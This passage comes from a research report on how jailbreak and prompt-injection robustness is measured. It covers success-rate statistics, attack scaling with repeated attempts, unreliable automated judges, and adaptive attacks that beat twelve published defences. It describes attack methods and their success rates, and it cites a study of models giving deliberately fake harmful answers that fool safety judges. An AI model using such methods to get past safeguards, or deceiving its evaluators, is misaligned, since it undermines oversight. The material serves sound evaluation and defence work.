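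For zero successes in 520 prompts, Kaur gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the attack success rate. That bound is useful for a common failure but much less reassuring for a catastrophic one, since it would still allow 5,700 failures in every million requests of the same kind. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take nearly 3,000 prompts.

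These figures are valid only if each prompt provides independent evidence. In practice, test writers often produce prompts by varying a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. If prompts come in families of $m$ and outcomes within a family have correlation $\rho$, a standard correction divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$. For families of ten with a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly.

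A reader also has to know what the tester counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

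The rule of three assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who uses each refusal to improve the next attempt. If an expert sends 100 messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Setting $n=1$ in the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, so one failed campaign rules out almost nothing. Adding a second trial requires starting again with another expert or another random seed. Treating the 100 messages as independent attempts would lower the bound to 3% without justification.

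A failed campaign can be good evidence that a model is robust if the campaign would probably have succeeded against a weaker one. Suppose it breaks weak models 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. A failure is then nine times as likely against a strong model as against a weak one. If it instead breaks strong models 85% of the time, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely, and the tester has learned little. Estimating the success rate against weak models requires running the same campaign against a model already known to be weak. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

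### How success grows with repeated attempts

Testers can rarely afford as many attempts as a determined attacker, so they try to extrapolate. For any one goal the mathematics is simple, because the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. The average over many goals shrinks much more slowly, for reasons that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Suppose the one-shot rates of the goals are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of goals still unbroken after $K$ attempts is

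$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^K\,dp = \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

After 9 attempts, 10% of the goals remain unachieved, and after 99 attempts, 1%. Each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts, because attacks achieve the easy goals early and leave the hard ones. This is a power law, a curve in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law only when enough goals have one-shot rates very close to zero. Their data on jailbreaks of several leading models fitted this pattern. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which had no such group of very hard goals. Attacks on it achieved every goal within the allotted attempts, and their success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

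It follows that a tester who knows how one-shot rates vary across goals can predict the rest of the curve. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues describe that variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If $S(n)$ is the measured success within $n$ attempts, they predict success within a larger number $N$ as

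$$S(N) \approx 1 - \big(1-S(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $a$ depends on how many goals are very hard. If 60% of goals fall within 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested three attackers on two models with two judges. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious method, which puts each goal's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^K$, was off by 12 points. It predicts zero success for any goal with no successes in the first 100 attempts, so it tends to make a model look safer than it is. In one case the true figure was 93%, the obvious method gave 77%, and theirs gave 89%.

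How far such forecasts can extend depends on the goals that no attack has achieved yet. The beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success. *Depth, Not Breadth* found some goals that succeeded on nearly every attempt and many that never succeeded in 100, and had to add a separate group of goals with no chance of success. A hundred failures can't distinguish an impossible goal from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, but that difference determines how high the curve eventually rises.

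Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In his model, the share of unbroken goals falls increasingly fast relative to any fixed power law, so extrapolating one too far would understate the attacker's success. He fitted the model on up to 100 variations of each prompt and used it to predict results for up to 10,000. He tested open language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly attacked them by adding noise to their internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider using a commercial service couldn't do. He also excludes attackers that refine their attempts.

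*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to estimate risk at the scale of a public service. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful reply, even if none of the sampled replies was harmful. It then fits a trend to the ten riskiest queries and extends it to a larger number of queries. In 86% of the misuse tests that used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one, provided future queries come from the same source as the test queries and nobody adapts their queries to the model's replies.

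### Reporting curves and costs

A success rate measured at only one number of attempts can mislead a developer about which attack is the greater threat. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One used a trained model to add text to the request, and the other changed letters and capitalisation at random. The trained attack did better with one attempt, but the random attack had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Within 1,000 attempts, the random attack reached a 93% success rate, compared with 75% for the trained attack.

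Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna 7B, a small open model, reversed when each attack was limited to five replies from the model. Before that, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 replies, and an attack that embeds the request in a story succeeded 32% of the time with one. Under the five-reply limit, the story attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack also had its starting points cut from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, next to a curve for the unmodified request under the same conditions.

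An attack's settings can matter as much as the number of attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 versions of an attack that disguises requests in a code against Mistral-7B, another open model, with 100 goals. The best version succeeded on 81% of the goals, which is the rate for an attacker who already knows the best settings. The average version succeeded on 16%, the expected rate for an attacker who picks settings at random. At least one version succeeded on every goal, so an attacker who tried them all would reach 100%. That attacker would also make 36 attempts at each goal, so some of the rise from 81% to 100% may come from repetition alone.

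The number of attempts is an imperfect measure of effort, because an attempt may take a single query with one method and hours of computation with another. Timm and colleagues therefore estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than 75% of the goals in at least one area, such as biology or cybersecurity. They built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more from the same techniques. They tested the attacks on four models in June and July 2026.

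| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Average cost to find one at random | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | about $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | about $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | lower bound only | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | lower bound only | 0 |

The costs separate the models clearly, but they apply to an attacker who searches at random. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. For the two models that nobody broke, the researchers could estimate only a minimum cost, for the same reason that zero successes give only an upper bound on a success rate. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

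*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) adjusts the success rate for effort by giving full credit for a success on the first query and less for each additional step. Unlike the ordinary rate, this score is lower when a defence slows attackers down. But it can be the same for a model that is broken immediately on half the goals and one that is eventually broken on all of them, and a developer would want to treat the two models very differently.

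OpenAI plots attack success against the number of queries to the defending model, both for an attacker that keeps sampling new attacks and for one that revises its attacks based on the replies. Success rises with more queries in both cases. Which part of the curve matters depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. A company that suspends accounts after ten suspicious messages should look at the first ten attempts, and further along if attackers can easily open new accounts. A developer who lets anyone download the model can't limit attempts, and so has to consider the success rate the curve eventually reaches.

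## Judging whether an attack succeeded

A program can check whether an attack on the publisher's chatbot succeeded by searching the replies for the murderer's name, but for most harmful requests, no single word shows that an attack worked. A red team that tries 200 goals 100 times each has 20,000 replies to assess, which is too many for people to read. Testers therefore use an automated judge, and the choice of judge can change the result as much as the choice of attack.

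### Kinds of judge

The judge that needs the least computation searches a reply for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a widely used list of 37 phrases that includes "never" and "is not". With this list, a fully compliant reply that contains the word "never" counts as a refusal. The method also counts harmless rambling as a success if it contains none of the phrases.

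A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to recognise harmful text. The HarmBench classifier, which comes with the prompt collection of the same name, takes both the request and the reply as input, while OpenAI's Moderation service takes only the reply. A classifier can detect only the kinds of harm it was trained on. Wan and colleagues ran a toxic-language classifier on 1,040 replies, 48 of which a human had labelled as successful attacks. It flagged three replies but missed all 48 successful attacks, because harmful instructions rarely use toxic words.

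Many testers prompt a general-purpose model to act as the judge. Some prompts only ask it to rate harm from 1 to 5, while others give it a detailed rubric. The StrongREJECT rubric first checks whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing it is. JADES splits the harmful request into smaller questions, weights them by importance, and scores the reply on each. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels and found that JADES agreed with the labels most closely, followed by StrongREJECT. Mu used the same general-purpose model for every judge that needed one, and chose a model without the usual refusals because an ordinary one might decline to assess harmful text.

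Testers usually check these tools against human judgments, but people can't always tell whether an answer would work. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who programs can assess code, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

Sometimes a judge can check directly for an attack's effect, as in the tests by Guo and colleagues, where a small program checks each task. For software agents, the effect might be a deleted file or a message sent to the wrong person. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) counts an attack on an agent as successful only if the log of the agent's actions shows the intended effect, so merely reading malicious text doesn't count. Manual checks agreed with 94% of one judge's verdicts and 98% of another's. In every disagreement, the judge had reported a success when the effect hadn't occurred. This approach doesn't help with requests for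 dangerous instructions, because the harm would happen later and somewhere else.

### Compliance and consequence

A judge may assess whether the model did what the request asked or whether its reply could cause harm. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked to write fake news and produces a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it is false. The model has complied, but the headline is unlikely to mislead anyone. A judge that checks replies against a list of refusal phrases would count this as a successful attack, whereas a person assessing the danger might not.

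One criterion for success depends on how serious the request is. For weapons or hacking, a reply counts as a success if it provides steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the reply must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count. In one case, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a sauce recipe instead. The attack counted as a failure because the reply didn't carry out the request.

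Most researchers don't explicitly choose a definition of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences and found that only five developed their own definition. Another 23 adopted one from earlier work, 23 gave none, and 18 left the decision to the judging model. Some papers did more than one of these. To judge whether attacks succeeded, 39 papers used safety classifiers, 35 used prompted models, 14 checked for refusal phrases, and 13 used human judges.

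### Two error rates

A judge can miss a real success or report a false one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If an attack really succeeds with probability $\alpha$, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected attack success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha).$$

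The measured attack success rate includes both the real successes that the judge detects and the failures that it mistakes for successes. In one example, two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, but their measured rates differ by 14 percentage points.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
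| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System A's measured attack success rate is $0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=0.46$. The judge misses more successes on A and raises more false alarms on B, so B looks weaker. Reporting only that the judge is "80% accurate" would hide this difference in its errors.

Chouldechova and colleagues also cite real cases. The developers of one jailbreak noticed that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply, which rarely happened with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge put the jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT ranked the two models the other way round, with 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

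False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a judge detects 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 harmful replies and about 20 harmless ones. The measured success rate is 2.9% instead of 1%, and the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is only 31%. If half of all replies were harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 98%. Precision measured on one set of replies therefore may not apply to another.

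### False positives under repeated attempts

When a goal counts as achieved if any attempt succeeds, a single false positive from the judge is enough to record a false success. If the judge wrongly flags harmless replies with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ harmless replies is $1-(1-f)^K$. Even an $f$ of 0.1% is too high for this test, because a model that gives 1,000 harmless replies to a request will appear broken 63% of the time, and one that gives 10,000 will almost certainly appear broken.

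In practice, a judge's errors are correlated. It may repeatedly flag a model's harmless replies to one request but never flag its replies to another. False successes then cluster on some goals, and the total may be lower than the formula predicts, though more attempts still can't reduce it.

Using a judge to guide an attack's search can make the judge's errors more frequent, because the search selects replies that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are harmful. The same can happen when the judge's verdict is used as a training reward.

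### Testing judges on flagged replies

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested judges on replies that attacks had produced. They chose 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and attacked four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. The five attacks were:

- repeatedly asking the plain question
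- the gradient search GCG
- a version of GCG guided by a judge
- PAIR, in which a second model revises the prompt
- Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of the request

A version of StrongREJECT first screened all the replies, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. Most of the others were refusals or irrelevant text, and labelling them would have used up the budget. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid others to label another 4,272. Labellers rated each reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They ignored accuracy, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful.

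Only 22% of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts were correct. People judged 1,437 of the replies it flagged to be harmful and 5,205 to be harmless. The paper swaps the percentages, printing 78% harmful and 22% harmless.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used 2,746 of the labelled replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better, at 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. On replies to plain questions, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% accurate for the larger Gemma.

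Changing the score threshold for counting a reply as harmful didn't solve the problem. On Llama's replies, JailJudge scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. When that rate is close to 50%, no threshold can separate the harmful replies from the harmless ones.

Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision to estimate how judging errors affect published results. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. They also found that replies didn't consistently become more harmful as the attacks were refined, so some of the apparent progress may come from judging errors.

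One recommendation is to collect several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71% with five replies and 92% with ten. The gain will be smaller if the judge keeps making the same mistake about the same request.

### Eight judges on the same replies

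Wan and colleagues compared eight judges on the same replies, without first selecting the ones that looked harmful. They attacked Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct with a low-budget version of GCG, using all 520 requests in AdvBench. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies under a criterion fixed in advance, without seeing the judges' verdicts.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Missed successes | False alarms | Kappa |
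|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
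| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human label on 92% of replies, but because nearly all the replies were failures, chance would have produced 90% agreement, so its kappa is only 0.21. A judge that labeled every reply a failure would have been right 95% of the time with a kappa of 0.

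A judge can also give a plausible overall success rate while missing most of the successful attacks. OpenAI Moderation detected only 13 of the 48 successes, but its 45 false alarms offset the 35 it missed. Across both models, it measured a success rate of 5.6%, fairly close to the 4.6% in the human labels.

The errors didn't cancel out within each model. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable. The human labels showed little difference between the two. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the gap found by OpenAI Moderation, the least accurate judge, remained statistically significant.

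The two judges failed on different kinds of reply. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, including 14 in which the model answered requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's replies. The refusal-phrase list identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. OpenAI Moderation checks only the reply, and it can flag a refusal because it mentions bombs.

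The measured success rate also depends on the threshold for success. Counting ratings of 3 or more on the 1–5 scale as successes gave a rate of 4.6%. Counting only ratings of 5, as some published work does, gave 1.3% for the same set of ratings.

Large differences between attacks were much less sensitive to the choice of judge. Wan and colleagues also tried a white-box attack that suppresses the internal activity associated with refusal. It was far more successful than GCG under all eight judges, by margins of 58 to 91 points.

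### Why the two studies disagree

The HarmBench classifier did little better than guessing in the first study but agreed with the human label on 97% of replies in the second. The main reason for this difference is probably how the researchers chose the replies.

The second study included every reply, and most were easy to judge. The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies, unanimously accepted 10, and disagreed on the other 112. Nearly all of OpenAI Moderation's 80 errors were among those 112, so it was right on only about a third of them. GPT-4o, when given a yes-or-no question and stated criteria, was right on nearly nine in ten. Testing only on disputed replies can therefore lower one judge's measured accuracy much more than another's.

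Schwinn and colleagues used a harsher selection, because StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless reply in their sample as harmful. Other judges that rely on similar cues are likely to make the same mistake. When the researchers picked replies that all the other judges had got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell considerably, to as low as 17%. It would have stayed about the same if the judges' errors had been unrelated. The near-chance accuracy they report applies to suspicious replies, and is little guide to how well the judges handle a model's replies in general.

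Mu's comparison helps separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of selecting replies another judge had flagged. One of its two datasets has 330 replies that weren't refusals, 73 of which people had labelled as successes. JADES was right on 95% of the replies. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was right on 86%, but only 65% of the successes it reported were real. A judge that rejected every reply would have been right on 78%. Judging is therefore harder without the obvious refusals, but not as hard as in the first study. The datasets come from the teams behind JADES and another of the judges, so they may favour judges built on similar definitions of success.

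The two studies also used different labelling criteria. The first counted compliance as success even if the content was useless, while the second required plausible harm for less serious requests. The first study's criterion is more permissive in such cases, so this difference probably doesn't explain why people rejected so many of StrongREJECT's verdicts. The attacks may explain part of the gap, since Best-of-N and the judge-guided version of GCG tend to find replies that a judge scores highly.

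Judging one reply per goal is similar to the second study. Searching thousands of replies and stopping at the first one a judge flags is closer to the first study, and gives the tester much more reason to doubt the result.

### Judges that miss successes

Other judges underestimate how often attacks succeed. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier and three small prompted models on 596 human-labelled replies, about 45% of which were harmful. Gao's figures for each judge's precision and true positive rate imply very different success rates for the same replies.

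| Judge | Precision | True positive rate | Measured success rate | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

Multiplying by precision works well for the classifier but not for the other three. The multiplication removes only the false alarms, which leaves

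$$\text{ASR}\times\text{precision} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha.$$

This is close to the true rate $\alpha$ only if the judge detects nearly every success. The correction that Schwinn and colleagues used depends on the same condition. They couldn't measure how many successes StrongREJECT had missed, because nobody labelled the replies it rejected.

The prompted models were also easy to mislead. When Gao put a refusal sentence in front of a harmful reply, these models changed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. The HarmBench classifier almost never changed its verdict, but a gradient search using its parameters found meaningless strings that reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts. The prompted models had at most 7 billion parameters, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger models with better instructions may do better.

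Even a carefully designed judge can miss many successes. Timm and colleagues checked the three-part judge behind their leaderboard against 600 human labels. It wrongly marked only 2.3% of failed attacks as successful, but it missed 23.6% of successful ones. The miss rate ranged from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. If the average rates applied to every attack, one that actually succeeded on 90% of goals would score about 69%, below the 75% they require for a universal jailbreak.

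*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a similar bias in a sample of 618 replies, most of which were difficult for the automatic judge. The human annotator counted 494 successful attacks, while the automated judging counted 402. Using the human verdicts where available raised the success rate by up to six points, depending on the safeguard. Judge error can therefore make success rates too high or too low, so a tester can't assume that published rates are too high.

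### Answers that only sound harmful

A model can also answer a harmful request with something that sounds dangerous but is deliberately wrong. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2026) found that some leading models tend to do this rather than refuse, even when refusal is available. The tendency varied unpredictably among models from the same family, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes.

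These fake answers fooled every tested judge that reads only the output. Models were instructed to write them for the test, so the result shows that these judges can't recognise fake answers, but not how often such answers occur in ordinary red-teaming. If a model gave a useless answer to every request and the judge accepted them all, the attack success rate would be 100% even though nobody had received dangerous help.

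Asking people to judge the replies may not help, because an annotator would need to know the subject well enough to spot the error. Even then, some criteria would count the fake reply as a success. Under Wan and colleagues' criterion, steps towards a weapon count as a success even if they wouldn't work. A developer who measures compliance may want that result, but one who wants to know how much danger an attacker could cause needs an expert or a practical test.

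Panfilov and colleagues found that linear probes could reliably detect the fakes. A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity instead of its words, so it requires access that outside testers often lack. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on other kinds of deception. It detected 95–99% of deceptive replies with false alarms on 1% of unrelated chat, but the researchers still considered it too weak to serve as a robust defence.

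Fake answers can waste an attacker's time and mislead an automated search. Before a developer could use them as a safeguard, someone would have to check that the errors make the answers useless, but the judges that would normally do this mistake fake answers for real ones.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a tester knows both of a judge's error rates, solving the earlier equation for the true rate removes the bias:

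$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For System A this gives $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16)=0.5$, and for System B it gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)=0.5$, so the 14-point gap disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates on a human-labelled sample and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final confidence interval.

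The correction works badly for a weak judge, because the denominator is then close to zero. A judge that flags 55% of harmful replies and 45% of harmless ones has a denominator of 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a tester can reuse error rates from one model for another only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both.

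An alternative starts with the success rate in a human-labelled sample of replies from the model under test. The tester runs the judge on both that sample and the full set of replies, then adjusts the human-labelled rate by some fraction of the difference between the judge's two success rates. This avoids using the judge's error rates from another model, but requires new human labels for each model tested.

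Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and attack method. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) applies this kind of check to a comparison of four versions of an image-based attack. A person labelled 250 replies, with extra examples near the judge's threshold, where errors are most likely. The person and the judge agreed on only 80% of them. Using the human labels instead would have changed the estimated success rates by between −3 and +7 points, but not the study's main conclusions. A fairly inaccurate judge can therefore still be useful for comparing conditions if its errors are similar across them.

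Using several judges helps show whether a conclusion depends on one of them, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Schwinn and colleagues found that, for some requests, their judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A judge may also be unable to handle a particular attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran twelve attacks for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* but left one out of their results because of a limitation in their judge.

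When a test makes many attempts per goal, the judge needs an extremely low false positive rate, and verifying that rate takes a lot of labeling. If a tester labels 3,000 harmless replies and the judge flags none of them, the tester can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.1% (by the rule of three), which is still too high for a test with 1,000 attempts per goal. Having a person read the flagged replies for each goal until one proves harmful is usually less work. Someone also has to read a random sample of the unflagged replies to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

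## Fixed test sets and attackers that adapt

Even with a perfect judge, a test shows only how a safeguard handled the attacks in that test. Many developers use a static test set, a collection of attacks written before the safeguard existed and reused unchanged. An adaptive attacker instead uses feedback from the safeguard to develop attacks against it. One published defence had an attack success rate of 2% in a static test and 96% in an adaptive one.

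### What a static test set offers

Suppose the publisher keeps 200 old attacks on its chatbot and runs them on every new version. Because the attacks stay the same, any change in the number of successes comes from the chatbot or from chance. A jump from 5 successes to 40 is a clear warning that an update has broken something. An adaptive attacker is less useful for comparing versions because it writes different attacks for each one, so more successes could mean a weaker chatbot or just a luckier search.

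Static tests also take little compute, since each attack takes one query. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) gave an adaptive attacker only ten attempts per goal, but each goal still took about four minutes on a consumer graphics card, and eight such tests took about 165 hours.

A shared test also lets research groups compare their results. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine ways of testing in earlier work, which made most published figures impossible to compare. Changing the maximum length of the model's reply could alone change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They fixed that length at 512 tokens, wrote 510 harmful behaviours to serve as goals, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They found that every attack did poorly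 against at least one model and that every model was weak against at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, though families differed a lot. Separate studies that each tried a few attacks on their own goals could not have established these patterns.

HarmBench has a fixed set of goals, but not all of its attacks are fixed. Some of its methods, including GCG and PAIR, search for a new attack on each model, while others reuse prompts that people wrote earlier. None targets the design of a particular defence. Researchers can turn the goals into a purely static test by giving each one to the model once, as Bayoumi and colleagues did.

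### Why the score stops measuring robustness

The most obvious problem with a fixed test set is that developers can train on it. Mazeika and colleagues reserved 410 of their behaviours for testing and forbade developers to tune on them, but the list is public, so the rule works only if developers follow it. A developer can also fit a defence to a test without training on it, for example by trying ten versions and keeping the one with the lowest score. Companies also block attacks that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues expected this to weaken published prompts, so for their leaderboard they mostly rebuilt known techniques in new wording.

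Over time, new models come to resist the attacks in a fixed test set. Bayoumi and colleagues first tried two older collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, on models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 0.7% and 2.2% of the time, respectively, which left almost no room for a defence to improve the results. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests. A saturated test can still reveal a regression, but it can't show which of two good models is more robust.

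Old attacks can be weak evidence of a model's robustness even if nobody has trained on them, because they exploit the weaknesses of the systems they were written for. Bayoumi and colleagues replayed attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model once each against a Llama model behind the same defence, and only 7% worked. Llama was harder to attack in general, and a good attack can fail once by chance, so 7% probably understates how well the attacks transfer. Still, attacks that beat one model are a poor guide to the weaknesses of another.

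Testers can slow this decay by renewing the attacks. Timm and colleagues built theirs from 67 techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a new edition of the test can use combinations that no developer has seen. They treat the result as a minimum standard. A model that fails is vulnerable to publicly known methods that take little effort, but passing doesn't show that a model is secure.

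### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences fall into four classes:

- Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the model's input. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that its developers optimised against known attacks.
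- Trained defences adjust the model itself, using examples of attacks.
- Detectors are classifiers placed around the model.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel, for example, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails.

Nasr and colleagues drew their attacks from four families: gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of the defence's paper and let it run 32 sessions of five attempts on each goal. The evolutionary search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers took part in a contest with more than 500 entrants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

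Eight of the defences were tested against prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a software agent handles messages, travel and office work while the attacker controls some of the text it reads. The table gives the best result of the automated attacks.

| Class | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
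| Trained | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Trained | StruQ | 100% |
| Trained | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI | 90% |
| Detector | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Detector | Model Armor | 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 95% |

The figures for the detectors and the first two prompting defences come from tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for MELON come from tests with Llama 3.3 70B. MetaSecAlign is the defence that went from 2% to 96%, both measured on AgentDojo. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% with it. In the contest, people beat every challenge.

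Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge don't explain the results. However, they used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, and they warn against using the figures to rank the defences.

### What the defences still added

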